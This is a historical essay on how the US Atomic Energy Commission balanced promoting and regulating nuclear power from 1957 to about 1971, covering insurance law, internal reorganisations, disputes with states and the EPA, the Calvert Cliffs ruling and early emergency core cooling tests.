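The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 again involved both of the AEC's missions, this time with a better result for safety. Companies did not want to run reactors without enough insurance, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. That was far more than they offered any other industry, but it might not pay for a serious accident. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress acted.

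At Anderson's request, the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York estimate how much damage a reactor accident could do. The researchers calculated that if a reactor about thirty miles from a major city released half of its radioactive fission products, the accident might kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. The researchers warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

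The researchers chose pessimistic values where the uncertainties in the worst case were large. This was to the AEC's credit, because it was asking Congress to help an industry grow while supplying a report on how badly that industry might hurt people.

Representative Melvin Price and Senator Anderson proposed that the government add $500 million of cover to the $60 million from private insurers. The AEC had at first opposed any ceiling, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Anderson wanted to limit the government's commitment and chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. The combined cover came to 8 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case, although Congress could vote more money later.

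Anderson then attached his safety reforms to the insurance bill. They made the ACRS a statutory body and required published reports and public hearings. The AEC disliked all three changes because its officials expected delays, extra work and less candid advice. They had already begun publishing summaries of their safety reviews, hoping Congress would leave the law unchanged. But they wanted the insurance badly enough to accept the reforms, and President Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1957.

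Walker describes the act as largely promotional in motive but regulatory in effect, because it protected accident victims. Anderson's reforms were also partly promotional, since he believed that a more open process would win public confidence and speed up development. The AEC also knew that a bad accident could set the industry back many years. Promotion and safety therefore sometimes supported each other, particularly when officials considered the long term.

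The act left the final decision with the commissioners, who could still overrule their experts as they had in the Detroit case, though they would now have to do it in public. Holifield proposed barring the AEC from issuing a licence after an unfavourable ACRS report, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Anderson had raised the idea of a separate regulatory agency, but his staff advised in 1957 that it was too early.

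### Money and people

Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). Manufacturers were soon selling plants of around 1,000 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. The regulatory staff had to judge designs that manufacturers had scaled up on paper.

The AEC's regulatory staff grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, so the work per employee more than quadrupled. Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

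It is hard to say how much of this came from the conflict of missions. The boom surprised everyone, and it might have overwhelmed a separate regulator too. But Walker also found that other AEC offices saw regulation as a backwater and worried that zealous regulators might interfere with their programmes. Keeping the regulatory staff small and overworked seemed to suit them. A separate agency might have had trouble getting money from Congress, but it would not have shared its commissioners with those offices.

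The regulators also depended on other people's knowledge. When Price's staff reviewed the Detroit breeder, they had no research capability of their own and got most of their information from the company, the ACRS and the AEC division that was developing reactors. Hiring more people to read applications would not have changed this dependence.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, compared what the AEC spent on regulating nuclear power with what it spent on developing it. Regulation received $9 million of a combined $239 million (3.8 percent) in fiscal year 1969 and $54 million of $386 million (14.0 percent) by 1974. The committee called the regulatory staff "weak and undernourished" compared with the agency's development staff.

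The committee was arguing for a bill to divide the AEC, and its comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Developing a new reactor costs far more than reviewing one, so even a generous budget for regulation would look small beside the budget for development. The same figures also show that regulatory spending for each nuclear plant running, under construction or planned rose from about $87,000 in 1969 to about $219,000 in 1974, before adjusting for inflation.

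But the money came late. By the time the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey began commercial operation in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for thirty-eight larger plants.

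## Attempts to separate the two roles inside the Commission

The AEC could keep both of its missions and reduce the conflict between them by assigning promotion and regulation to different staff under the same commissioners. At a minimum, regulation has its own staff, so no official has to both encourage a project and judge it. If that staff also reports separately to the commissioners, a manager responsible for getting reactors built cannot block its warnings. A separate building makes casual pressure less likely, and a separate research budget lets regulators order the experiments they need without asking the developers. A commission can also put one member in sole charge of safety, although the others may still be able to outvote that member.

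The AEC took several of these steps between 1957 and 1973, often because it feared that Congress would otherwise do something more drastic.

### Separate staff

Until December 1957 the AEC had no separate regulatory staff. Harold Price's Division of Civilian Application both licensed private reactors and encouraged companies to build them. After the dispute over the Detroit breeder, Senator Anderson told the Joint Committee's staff to study whether to move regulation out of the AEC altogether, and the agency prepared its defence.

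In December 1956, Price and William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, wrote a paper for the commissioners. They conceded that combining the two jobs in one division invited criticism, "whether justified or not", but they opposed a separate agency, mainly because they doubted it could recruit good scientists. They thought such scientists would become regulators only if they belonged to a respected technical team and could keep learning from colleagues. A separate agency would also lose the day-to-day advice that the AEC's physicists, chemists and metallurgists gave the regulatory staff.

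The other main argument for keeping both roles in one commission was that a single body answerable to Congress and the president should weigh safety against the benefits of nuclear power. On this view, resolving the conflict between the two missions was properly part of the commissioners' job. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to separate the promotional and regulatory staffs, but not to put them under different leaders.

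The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Study of AEC procedures and organization in licensing of reactor facilities* (1957) made no formal recommendation. David Toll, the staff lawyer who wrote it, saw advantages in separating the two roles more sharply but worried that this would further strain scarce technical staff. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he thought the arguments against a separate agency were "perhaps more persuasive" in 1957 than they would be once atomic power was commercial, and he suggested studying the idea further.

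Toll also discussed a halfway measure, a three-member board inside the AEC, appointed by the president, that would have the final say on licences while the commissioners continued to write the rules. AEC staff called this unworkable because it would create an independent group within the agency.

The commissioners chose the mildest remedy. In December 1957 they moved the promotional work of Price's division to other offices and replaced the division with a Division of Licensing and Regulation, which he also headed. Price still reported to the general manager, who also supervised reactor development and weapons production. In November 1959 the commissioners tried to raise the standing of regulation by creating an assistant general manager for it. But Price then needed the new official's agreement before he could take an issue to the commissioners.

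### A separate reporting line

In August 1960 Commissioner Loren Olson, a lawyer who had succeeded Mitchell as general counsel, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) how to improve regulation. The committee replied on 13 December with *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1960), which called for separating regulation from development "at the highest level practicable". It acknowledged that two agencies might achieve this, but preferred to keep both functions inside the AEC for the time being. It wanted one commissioner to make safety a special concern, and the staff who reviewed, inspected and licensed reactors to be entirely separate from the staff who developed them. It also asked that the regulatory staff have "some influence" on safety research, a modest request that suggests they had little.

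Olson pursued the second idea, proposing a Director of Regulation who would answer only to the commissioners. Thirteen officers already reported to the general manager, and Olson thought the manager could no longer give regulation informed attention. He also thought it wrong in principle for regulators to work under people with promotional duties.

The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, thought the change premature and warned that it would duplicate support staff and burden the commissioners with coordinating the two sides. The commissioners adopted it anyway, and Price became the first director in mid-March 1961. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the commissioners also acted because they recognised that the Joint Committee might otherwise impose a reorganisation they liked less, perhaps even separate agencies. Olson's report leaves out this motive.

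Two other proposals appeared the same month. In one of them, *The Atomic Energy Commission and Regulating Nuclear Facilities*, Berman and Hydeman (1961) concluded that complete separation was the only acceptable course. The two former AEC lawyers had spent a year studying the agency's records for the University of Michigan Law School. They wanted a single administrator to run the promotional agency and a three-member board to run the regulatory one. When reporters asked President Kennedy about the study, he disagreed and said there was a "fair balance today" between development and regulation.

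The Joint Committee's staff thought Berman and Hydeman's plan too extreme for such a young industry and worried more about technical competence. The examiners who presided over the AEC's public hearings were lawyers, and the ACRS worked only part-time. The staff thought the system's most serious fault was that it had no qualified body to check the regulators' findings.

They therefore revived the idea of a licensing board, with two technical members and one expert in administrative procedure. The president would appoint the members, and the commissioners could not overturn the board's licensing decisions. The board would also review the government's own reactors. This was the most thorough internal separation anyone proposed in these years, because it would have taken licensing decisions away from the commissioners while keeping the experts in one agency.

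The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought any of the three plans could work with good people in charge, but it favoured the licensing board in its letter of 8 April 1961, *Joint Committee's Staff Study on Improving the AEC Regulatory Process*. It opposed a separate agency because it believed regulators could draw on the knowledge of the AEC and its contractors most effectively from inside the AEC. It also raised a problem that the new Director of Regulation did not solve: the AEC's own reactors ought to protect the public as well as licensed ones did, but it was not yet clear how the director's work would extend to them.

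The Joint Committee asked industry leaders and law professors for their views and received thirty-three replies. Most supported both the new director and a licensing board, and few wanted a separate agency. Many of the replies came from utilities and manufacturers, which had little reason to support breaking up an agency that was helping them.

### Judges whom the commissioners appointed

Olson opposed the licensing board at first. At a hearing in June 1961, he mentioned that the AEC had given its hearing examiner an assistant with technical training. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, asked what would happen if the AEC added one more assistant "and called it a Board". Olson liked the idea, as long as the board stayed under the commissioners' authority.

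Congress passed the compromise in August 1962. The commissioners would choose the members of each Atomic Safety and Licensing Board and could review its decisions, so the Joint Committee gave up the independence its staff had wanted for the boards. The boards brought outsiders into licensing, but the shortage of experts limited the AEC's choice of them. Four of the eleven technical members on the first panel worked at laboratories that contractors ran for the AEC.

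The boards soon also lost some of their technical role. In January 1965 the AEC asked seven people to review its licensing system. Mitchell, by then in private practice, chaired the group, and nearly all the others worked for or advised utilities and reactor manufacturers. The Regulatory Review Panel (1965) had "every confidence" that the AEC was protecting the public. Its main complaint was that companies waited too long for a construction permit, at least a year after deciding to build a plant. It counted five technical reviews of each reactor, including the applicant's own, and argued that repeated reviews did not provide the most protection.

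The AEC then told the boards not to conduct a fresh technical review when nobody contested an application. Congress had put technical experts on the boards only a few years earlier to check the staff's work.

From 1957, once the AEC had announced a hearing, its licensing staff could discuss the merits of the case with the commissioners only on the public record. This rule protected the other parties, but it also meant the commissioners could not get private advice from the people who knew the plant best. They turned instead to other lawyers in the general counsel's office and to AEC divisions the rule did not cover. In the late 1960s the commissioners relaxed the rule for uncontested cases.

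The AEC's general counsel again considered a separate regulatory agency in October 1968. He thought one would offer "maximum objectivity and impartiality" in judging reactor safety, but would burden the AEC's other programmes and make informal consultation harder. The AEC again decided to wait. Walker records that Price and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg remarked in 1970 that the AEC had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years".

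In August 1969 the commissioners instead set up a three-member panel to hear some appeals against licensing decisions, over the objections of an industry committee that expected more delay. The commissioners kept the right to choose which appeals the panel heard and to review any decision that conflicted with existing policy or raised an important question of public policy. The panel relieved them of some cases but did little for the AEC's reputation. In January 1971 Price complained that the public saw "no distinction" between the staff, the ACRS, the boards and the commissioners, and regarded them all as part of the promotional effort.

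### Eighteen miles apart

In June 1963 the regulatory staff moved from the AEC's headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to an office building in Bethesda, eighteen miles away. The immediate reason was a shortage of space. The staff set up their own systems for mail, travel and records, and the move came to symbolize their separateness.

The separation probably made casual pressure from the development staff less likely, but it also distanced the regulators from the engineers whose everyday advice had been one of the main reasons for keeping a single agency.

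### The same commissioners

Under the new reporting line, regulators still reported to the people who promoted nuclear power, and no commissioner was solely responsible for safety. Olson took the lead on regulation until he left in 1962. Ramey, who joined the Commission that August, gave regulation more sustained attention than any of his colleagues and did the most to respond to the industry's critics. But both men also voted on promotion, and in 1966 an industry official called Ramey "industry's best friend on the Commission".

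In 1962 the Kennedy administration considered replacing all five commissioners with one administrator, who would have handled every function, including licensing. The commissioners endorsed the plan, partly under pressure from the White House. Chet Holifield, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, declined to hold hearings that year, and most observers thought he wanted to protect the committee's influence over the AEC. The plan would have made decisions faster, but it would have made one person responsible for both of the agency's conflicting missions.

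Price had direct access to the commissioners but little independence from them. He told the Joint Committee that he worked for the Commission under its "policy guidance". His staff could still be stubborn about particular plants. They kept reactors out of large cities, although utilities wanted to build close to their customers, and imposed stricter requirements on the steel vessels that hold reactor cores. The AEC's concerns about earthquakes also ended plans for plants at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California.

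The AEC was less willing to act against the industry's interests on general policy. The commissioners refused to make the staff's ban on city reactors official. Walker found that the agency also decided not to publish an update of Brookhaven's 1957 accident study, and then denied that the update existed, because it feared turning people against nuclear power. Internal separation seems to have given the staff some room to judge individual plants, but it left wider decisions to people who were also responsible for promoting the industry.

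James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg as chairman in 1971, thought the regulatory programme was in disarray. That October he had Price resign, after seventeen years in charge of regulation, and replaced him with another lawyer, L. Manning Muntzing. The AEC reorganised the regulatory side that autumn and again in 1972, when it split the staff into directorates for licensing, standards and inspection. The changes divided the work more clearly, but Muntzing still answered to the commissioners, who could remove him as they had removed Price.

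### Who ran the safety research

For most of this period, the division that developed reactors also ran the research into their safety. Regulators therefore relied on the developers to look for weaknesses in their own designs. The Director of Regulation could complain to the commissioners about this but could not order the experiments himself.

In an April 1961 letter, the ACRS listed safety problems that were getting "varying but not necessarily adequate attention", including the deterioration of reactor vessels with age and how to predict when a reactor would become unstable. Because some of these problems were connected, the committee wanted the AEC to organise the research as a whole. Four years later, the Regulatory Review Panel was still calling for better coordination between the regulatory staff and the divisions that planned safety research.

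The arrangement did the most damage in the dispute over emergency cooling tests. In 1973, under its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC moved safety research from the reactor development division to a new Division of Reactor Safety Research. The developers could no longer set the research priorities, but the new division reported to the general manager, so the regulators still did not control the research they relied on.

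## How the Commission lost parts of its authority before 1974

While the AEC was rearranging its own staff, outsiders were taking over parts of its work. Congress had given the agency authority over nuclear technology, but some of the technology's side effects fell within other bodies' responsibilities. X-ray machines also exposed people to radiation, coal-fired power stations also heated rivers, and states had their own duty to protect public health. Between 1959 and 1971, other agencies, state governments and a federal court all claimed a say in how these effects were regulated.

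### Fallout and the laws of 1959

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and radioactive debris fell on towns far from the test sites. Scientists disagreed sharply about how much harm these small doses of radiation did, and their argument made radiation a public issue. The AEC was poorly placed to settle the dispute because it made the American bombs and paid for most of the research into radiation's effects. According to Walker, it still supplied about 90 percent of national spending on that research in 1969.

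In 1959 President Eisenhower set up the Federal Radiation Council to advise him on radiation safety and give federal agencies general guidance. The council could not make the AEC follow its guidance, and both bodies took their radiation limits from the same private committee of experts. But the government now had a body concerned with radiation from any source, and its advice gave the AEC's regulatory staff an outside standard to compare with their own rules.

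Those rules set limits in rem, a unit of dose adjusted for how much damage each kind of radiation does. The AEC allowed workers at licensed plants an average of 5 rem a year and anyone outside the boundary a tenth of that, or 500 millirem. The council recommended that the average for a whole population stay below 170 millirem. Natural sources gave most people more than 100 millirem a year.

In 1959 Congress also allowed states to take over some nuclear licensing from the AEC. A state that signed an agreement with the Commission could license radioactive by-products, source material and small amounts of special nuclear material. A hospital in such a state would get its licence for cobalt-60 from the state government.

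Congress left reactors with the AEC, which feared that a maze of state rules would hold the industry back. In 1953, however, Eisenhower's National Security Council had expected states to take on more of the responsibility for reactor safety, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986).

### Warm rivers

A steam power station often draws water from a river to cool its used steam and returns the water ten to twenty degrees Fahrenheit warmer. The warm water is not radioactive, but it can kill fish, disrupt their breeding and make algae grow faster. Coal stations caused the same problem, although a nuclear station of similar size produced 40 to 50 percent more waste heat.

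In March 1966 the head of the federal Fish and Wildlife Service, Clarence Pautzke, told the AEC that it had authority over this heat. The AEC's lawyers answered that the 1954 Act limited the agency to regulating hazards peculiar to nuclear plants, which meant radiation. At a hearing that May, Representative John Dingell asked Harold Price what would happen if a proposed plant would do enormous damage to a river. Price said that the AEC "would be very unhappy" but could not refuse the licence for that reason.

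The Justice Department agreed with this reading of the law in 1968. A federal appeals court in Boston also agreed in January 1969, in a case New Hampshire brought over the Vermont Yankee plant, though the judges expressed their "utmost sympathy" for the state.

The AEC also opposed bills that would have widened its powers to cover the heat that nuclear stations released into rivers. No federal agency licensed coal stations, so only nuclear ones would have had to pay for cooling towers. This was a real difficulty with defining authority by technology, because a sensible rule would have covered every power station that heated a river, and the AEC had power over only nuclear ones.

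But its objection also protected the industry it was promoting. Commissioner James Ramey admitted in 1968 that he did not know whether cooling towers would significantly affect nuclear power's ability to compete. Walker concludes that the AEC held back because it feared discouraging the industry's growth and believed that burning more coal would do greater harm to the environment.

Congress eventually gave the decision to the states. The Water Quality Improvement Act of April 1970 required applicants for a federal licence for a plant that might affect water quality to show that it would meet the state's standards. The AEC had begun to support the bill after learning that many coal stations would also have to comply, because they needed permits from the Army Corps of Engineers to build on navigable waters. By then utilities had largely stopped resisting, and more than half of the eighty-five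 nuclear plants on order or under construction in early 1970 were designed with cooling systems.

### Minnesota sets a stricter limit

In 1967 Northern States Power began building a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi about thirty-five miles upstream of Minneapolis. The company needed a state permit to release waste into the river. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a former federal health official, to advise it. He found existing policy on radiation quite cautious but thought the plant could do better, and recommended limits about 2 or 3 percent as high as the AEC's. The state agency wrote his limits into the permit in May 1969.

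The AEC saw this as an intrusion on powers that Congress had reserved for it in 1959, and wanted the federal government to support the company in court. But President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, thought states should be free to set stricter rules, and the Justice Department stayed out of the case. When the company tried to settle, Ramey urged it to get a ruling instead, because other states might copy Minnesota.

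In February 1970 the company agreed to meet the state's limits but continued its lawsuit. That December a federal district judge ruled that Minnesota had no authority to regulate the plant's radioactive releases. An appeals court upheld the ruling two to one, and the Supreme Court affirmed it without a full review. The rulings rested on pre-emption, the doctrine that a state cannot enforce its own rules, even stricter ones, in a field Congress has reserved for the federal government.

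The judge had not considered whether the federal or Minnesota limits were better, so the AEC kept its power without showing that it had used it well. The National Governors' Conference unanimously backed the states' right to set their own limits. The company was willing to accept Minnesota's limits, which suggested that the federal limits were looser than necessary.

### Seventeen thousand cancers

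John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin made a more alarming case against the federal limits. Both worked at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, a weapons laboratory that the AEC funded. Gofman had run its programme on the health effects of radiation since 1963. In October 1969 they told an engineering symposium that if everyone in the country received 170 millirem a year, 17,000 more people would develop cancer annually. They later raised the figure to 32,000. They first asked for a tenfold cut in the limit and later for a limit of zero.

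They had taken the cancer rates of people exposed to high doses and assumed that the risk fell in proportion to the dose. The AEC replied that the same dose probably did less harm when spread over many years. It also pointed out that its limits applied at the boundary of a plant, so the whole population could not receive doses close to them. Theos Thompson, a nuclear engineer who had joined the commissioners in 1969, estimated that all the plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year.

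Most radiation experts rejected Gofman and Tamplin's assumptions, but much of the gap between the two estimates came from the different doses they assumed. By Gofman and Tamplin's own method, a hundredth of the dose would cause a hundredth of the cancers, or 170 a year. But the AEC was defending its limit partly by saying that hardly anyone would receive a dose near it. Craig Hosmer of the Joint Committee asked Thompson why the AEC could not then lower the limit, and did not get a satisfactory answer.

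The AEC's regulatory staff had been trying to tighten the rules since 1968. In March 1969 they proposed cutting the permitted radioactivity in water from power reactors to 1 percent of the existing limit. Offices responsible for plutonium production, naval reactors and peaceful nuclear explosions objected because they expected any stricter limit for power reactors to be extended to their own work. This conflict came from the AEC's broad scope, separate from its duty to promote nuclear power, because an agency that covered only civilian plants would have had no weapons reactors to protect.

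The commissioners rejected the sharp cuts in October 1969, then approved numerical targets in February 1970 over Thompson's dissent. Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, threatened to withdraw his support, so the commissioners dropped the numbers and told companies only to keep releases "as low as practicable". Many utilities and manufacturers complained that this instruction was too vague to design a plant around.

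In June 1971 the AEC proposed a target of about 5 millirem a year for someone living at a plant's boundary. This was a hundredth of the existing 500-millirem limit and a much larger cut than Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. But it was a design target, and the old limit remained in force. Gofman said that as long as it did, nothing had changed.

By then the dispute had also damaged the AEC's reputation. In 1970 Livermore transferred eleven of the twelve people who worked for Tamplin. The AEC and the laboratory blamed budget cuts, but Walker judges that the move was retaliation. He also thinks Gofman and Tamplin needlessly frightened the public with implausible estimates.

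### A new agency for pollution

In July 1970 Nixon announced that he was combining many federal pollution programmes in a new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA took over the Federal Radiation Council's work and the AEC's job of setting radiation limits for the general public. The AEC still set the limits for workers and regulated what each plant released, and in principle it would make each plant comply with the EPA's limits.

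In practice, it was hard to separate a limit on public exposure from a limit on what a plant released. When the AEC was preparing its 1971 targets, its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, argued about who should announce new limits first. Ruckelshaus wanted the EPA to go first because it needed to establish its credibility as the agency that set standards. Seaborg thought waiting would harm the AEC. Their staffs settled on wording that presented the targets as part of the AEC's control over plant releases.

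Walker thinks the AEC overrode Holifield's objections the second time partly because it feared losing ground to the EPA. If so, losing part of its authority helped make the AEC a stricter regulator of what it had left.

### Waste in Colorado and Kansas

Uranium mills left behind sandy waste called tailings, which contained radium and gave off radon, a radioactive gas. Builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, used tailings as fill under houses. The AEC maintained that it had no authority over this use and that it had told the states so in a form letter in 1961. When journalists and critics asked for the letter years later, no state health department could find a copy. Colorado officials had thought the AEC was in charge.

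By August 1970 the state had tested 534 buildings in the city and found 65 with radon above the level at which the U.S. Public Health Service recommended action. The AEC still denied legal responsibility but accepted moral responsibility, because the mills had produced the tailings while meeting the government's need for uranium. In June 1972 Congress authorised the AEC to pay 75 percent of the cost of the repairs. The AEC's narrow reading of its powers had left the hazard to states that often lacked the money or the interest to deal with it.

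The AEC clearly had authority over the highly radioactive waste from reprocessed reactor fuel. In June 1970 it announced plans to bury this waste in a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas. State geologists and politicians objected, and it emerged that old oil and gas wells and nearby salt mining might let water into the site. The AEC abandoned the plan in 1972. It still had legal power over the waste, but it also needed a suitable site, and Kansas officials knew more about the Lyons site than it did.

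### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to write a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Ramey had tried to get reactor licensing exempted, but Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine insisted on including it.

The AEC worried about delay. The average construction permit review had grown from about ten months in 1967 to about eighteen in 1970. The AEC's staff were trained in reactors and knew much less about rivers and wildlife. Under the rules it issued in December 1970, companies and AEC staff would write environmental statements, but a licensing board would examine environmental issues only if someone raised them. Where another agency had set a standard, the AEC would accept it as sufficient. Nobody could raise environmental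 issues in a case if the AEC had announced the hearing before 4 March 1971, and plants already under construction usually didn't need an environmental review until they needed an operating licence.

The general counsel of the White House's environmental council called this the best policy statement any agency had produced, but the AEC's own lawyers had warned the commissioners that they might lose in court.

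Three environmental groups challenged the rules in a case about two reactors that Baltimore Gas and Electric was building at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. The D.C. Circuit decided the case, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, on 23 July 1971. Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected all the AEC's main arguments and wrote that its "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act".

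In *Calvert Cliffs*, Wright held that Congress had made environmental protection part of the AEC's "basic mandate", so the agency could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for others to complain. It also could not rely on other agencies' standards, because Congress had told it to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental damage. A plant might meet every standard and still do damage that outweighed the benefits of its electricity.

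The ruling gave the AEC more work, and the agency could no longer limit its responsibility to radiation. For years it had insisted that it could not refuse a licence because a plant would heat a river, but now it had to take that heating into account. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), the decision was also an implicit warning to every other federal agency.

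Price told the commissioners that the decision affected sixty cases, involving eighty-three reactors. He hoped to hold the delay to six months if he could hire sixty more technical staff, but others expected it to last up to a year. The AEC decided in August not to appeal and rewrote its rules. Companies now had to compare a proposed plant's environmental harm with its benefits. They also had to discuss the effects of a range of possible accidents, except the most severe, which the AEC considered too unlikely.

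Walker calls the AEC's original response a major blunder, because its narrow reading of the law probably caused more delay than prompt compliance would have. The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power only partly explains the mistake. The Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours, had an even clearer development mission and accepted the new law much more willingly.

Schlesinger became chairman less than a month after the ruling. On 20 October he told a nuclear industry meeting in Bal Harbour, Florida, that the AEC had always fostered and protected the industry. He thought this had been right at the time, but said his audience should no longer expect the agency to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles". The agency's role, he said, was now "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest".

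Wright had objected to the AEC acting as an umpire that waited for others to raise a problem, while Schlesinger wanted it to be a referee that did not take the industry's side. The two demands were compatible, but Schlesinger's was hard to reconcile with the 1954 Act, which still required the AEC to encourage the industry. He could change the agency's attitude but not its legal duties. The dispute over emergency cooling systems was about to reach public hearings.

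## The dispute over emergency reactor cooling

The hearings were about the heat a reactor keeps producing after shutdown. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but the fragments of split atoms in the fuel still give off heat as they decay. According to Wikipedia's *Loss-of-coolant accident*, this decay heat starts at about 5 to 6 percent of full power. A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, which could generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would still give off 150 to 180 megawatts just after shutdown and some tens of megawatts several hours later. Thirty megawatts can boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second.

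Cooling water normally carries this heat away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the hot, high-pressure water rushes out as it turns to steam, a stage engineers call the blowdown. The fuel then heats up inside its cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold it. Most manufacturers made the cladding from zirconium, which reacts with steam at high temperatures. The reaction adds more heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and makes the metal brittle. If the tubes shatter, the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through, and then melt.

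The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) has to get water back to the core before this happens, by spraying it from above or flooding the vessel. In their worst case, AEC officials assumed that the largest pipe would break completely in two. According to a *Book Review* of Thomas Wellock's *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear power, they also assumed a power cut and the failure of the most important pump or other active part.

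### When the building might not hold

Until the mid-1960s the AEC did not depend much on emergency cooling, and some early plants had almost none. Experts believed that even if the core melted through its steel vessel, the containment building would hold in the radioactivity. They lost this confidence as reactors grew. A larger core gives off more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor and into the ground, an accident nicknamed the "China syndrome" after the direction the fuel would travel. The fuel might also set off a steam or chemical explosion that broke the building open.

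In a November 1965 letter, the ACRS warned the AEC's Glenn Seaborg that a large break in a reactor's steel vessel might also breach the containment. The AEC published the letter with its own statement and complained that the committee had given it no notice. The next summer the committee drafted a stronger letter about melting cores, and this time it showed the draft to Harold Price. The draft called for a vigorous research programme and for reactors that could withstand a melted core even if the ECCS failed.

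The commissioners met the committee on 8 September 1966 and asked it to hold the letter back. Some people already opposed a second reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, and the commissioners thought the public might misunderstand the letter. Seaborg feared that it could harm the industry and proposed a task force to study the problem first. The committee agreed, although some members protested that they had approved two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out.

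William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutes. Ergen warned the ACRS that a group with this membership might produce an overly optimistic report. He and a minority of his colleagues thought many of the report's conclusions were judgments rather than solid facts, and they considered writing a dissent until the others agreed to revisions. The commissioners then asked for more changes because they worried that readers would take the accident scenarios out of context.

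The Ergen report appeared in October 1967. Walker calls it the first official public statement that containment could fail after a loss of coolant. The report explained that if the ECCS did not work, a melted core might get through the containment within a few hours to a few days. Public safety therefore depended mainly on the ECCS. The task force thought existing systems were reliable enough, based mostly on small laboratory experiments, but wanted more research to confirm this. It recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on reactors that could survive without emergency cooling, although this was the question the ACRS had most wanted answered.

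The AEC gave the report little publicity, though it did not hide it. Its staff drafted several press releases, and the commissioners chose the least informative one, which did not indicate what the task force had found. The agency also withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to get.

### Money for the breeder

The AEC needed experiments to find out whether emergency cooling worked. For its Loss-of-Fluid Tests (LOFT) project, it was already building a small reactor in Idaho in which it could deliberately cause a loss of coolant. The project's original aim was to observe such an accident from start to finish, but in 1967 the AEC changed the aim to testing whether an emergency core cooling system could stop one. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, planned to start with small electrically heated models and to run the first tests with a nuclear core between May and December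 1971. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main nuclear tests to begin until late 1974.

LOFT was late for several reasons. The change of aim required a new design, which delayed construction by about two years. The AEC thought Phillips managed the work badly, and another company took over the main responsibility. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor. Phillips argued that because LOFT was meant to undergo an accident, the standards would cause long delays for little benefit.

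The project was also short of money. Shaw's division was developing the fast breeder while running safety research on light-water reactors, the water-cooled type that utilities were buying. The commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted the breeder quickly. The Bureau of the Budget refused the large increases in safety research that the AEC requested, so Shaw cut light-water research to pay for work on breeder safety. Spending on light-water safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Spending on breeder safety reached $7 million in fiscal year 1970.

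Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of LOFT's delay, and LOFT's own funding rose gradually in these years. Budget cuts did more harm to other experiments. The AEC suspended or ended some of them, its contractor in Idaho laid off researchers, and the ACRS complained. Price's regulatory staff wanted the results for licensing decisions, but Walker could not establish how strongly they objected to the cuts. He thinks protests would have failed because the commissioners supported Shaw.

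Few others wanted the research as much as the regulators did. Reactor manufacturers considered their designs safe enough and complained that the AEC was studying accidents that would almost certainly never happen. They saw no reason to pay for research into questions that the AEC and the ACRS had raised. The Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was licensing so many plants as safe. Licensing more plants therefore made the research harder to justify, although the regulators needed the research to know whether they should license them.

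### A nine-inch core

In November and December 1970 the Idaho researchers ran four small tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape, and then injected emergency water. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break as the original cooling water. In February 1971 the contractor reported "little or no cooling".

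The model was smaller than a power reactor and had a single loop of piping, while commercial plants had two to four, so water that failed to enter by one route had no other way to reach the core. The tests could not show that the ECCS in a real plant would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, and regulators were approving plants on the basis of similar predictions. One scientist who worked on the tests felt fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core, but said that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

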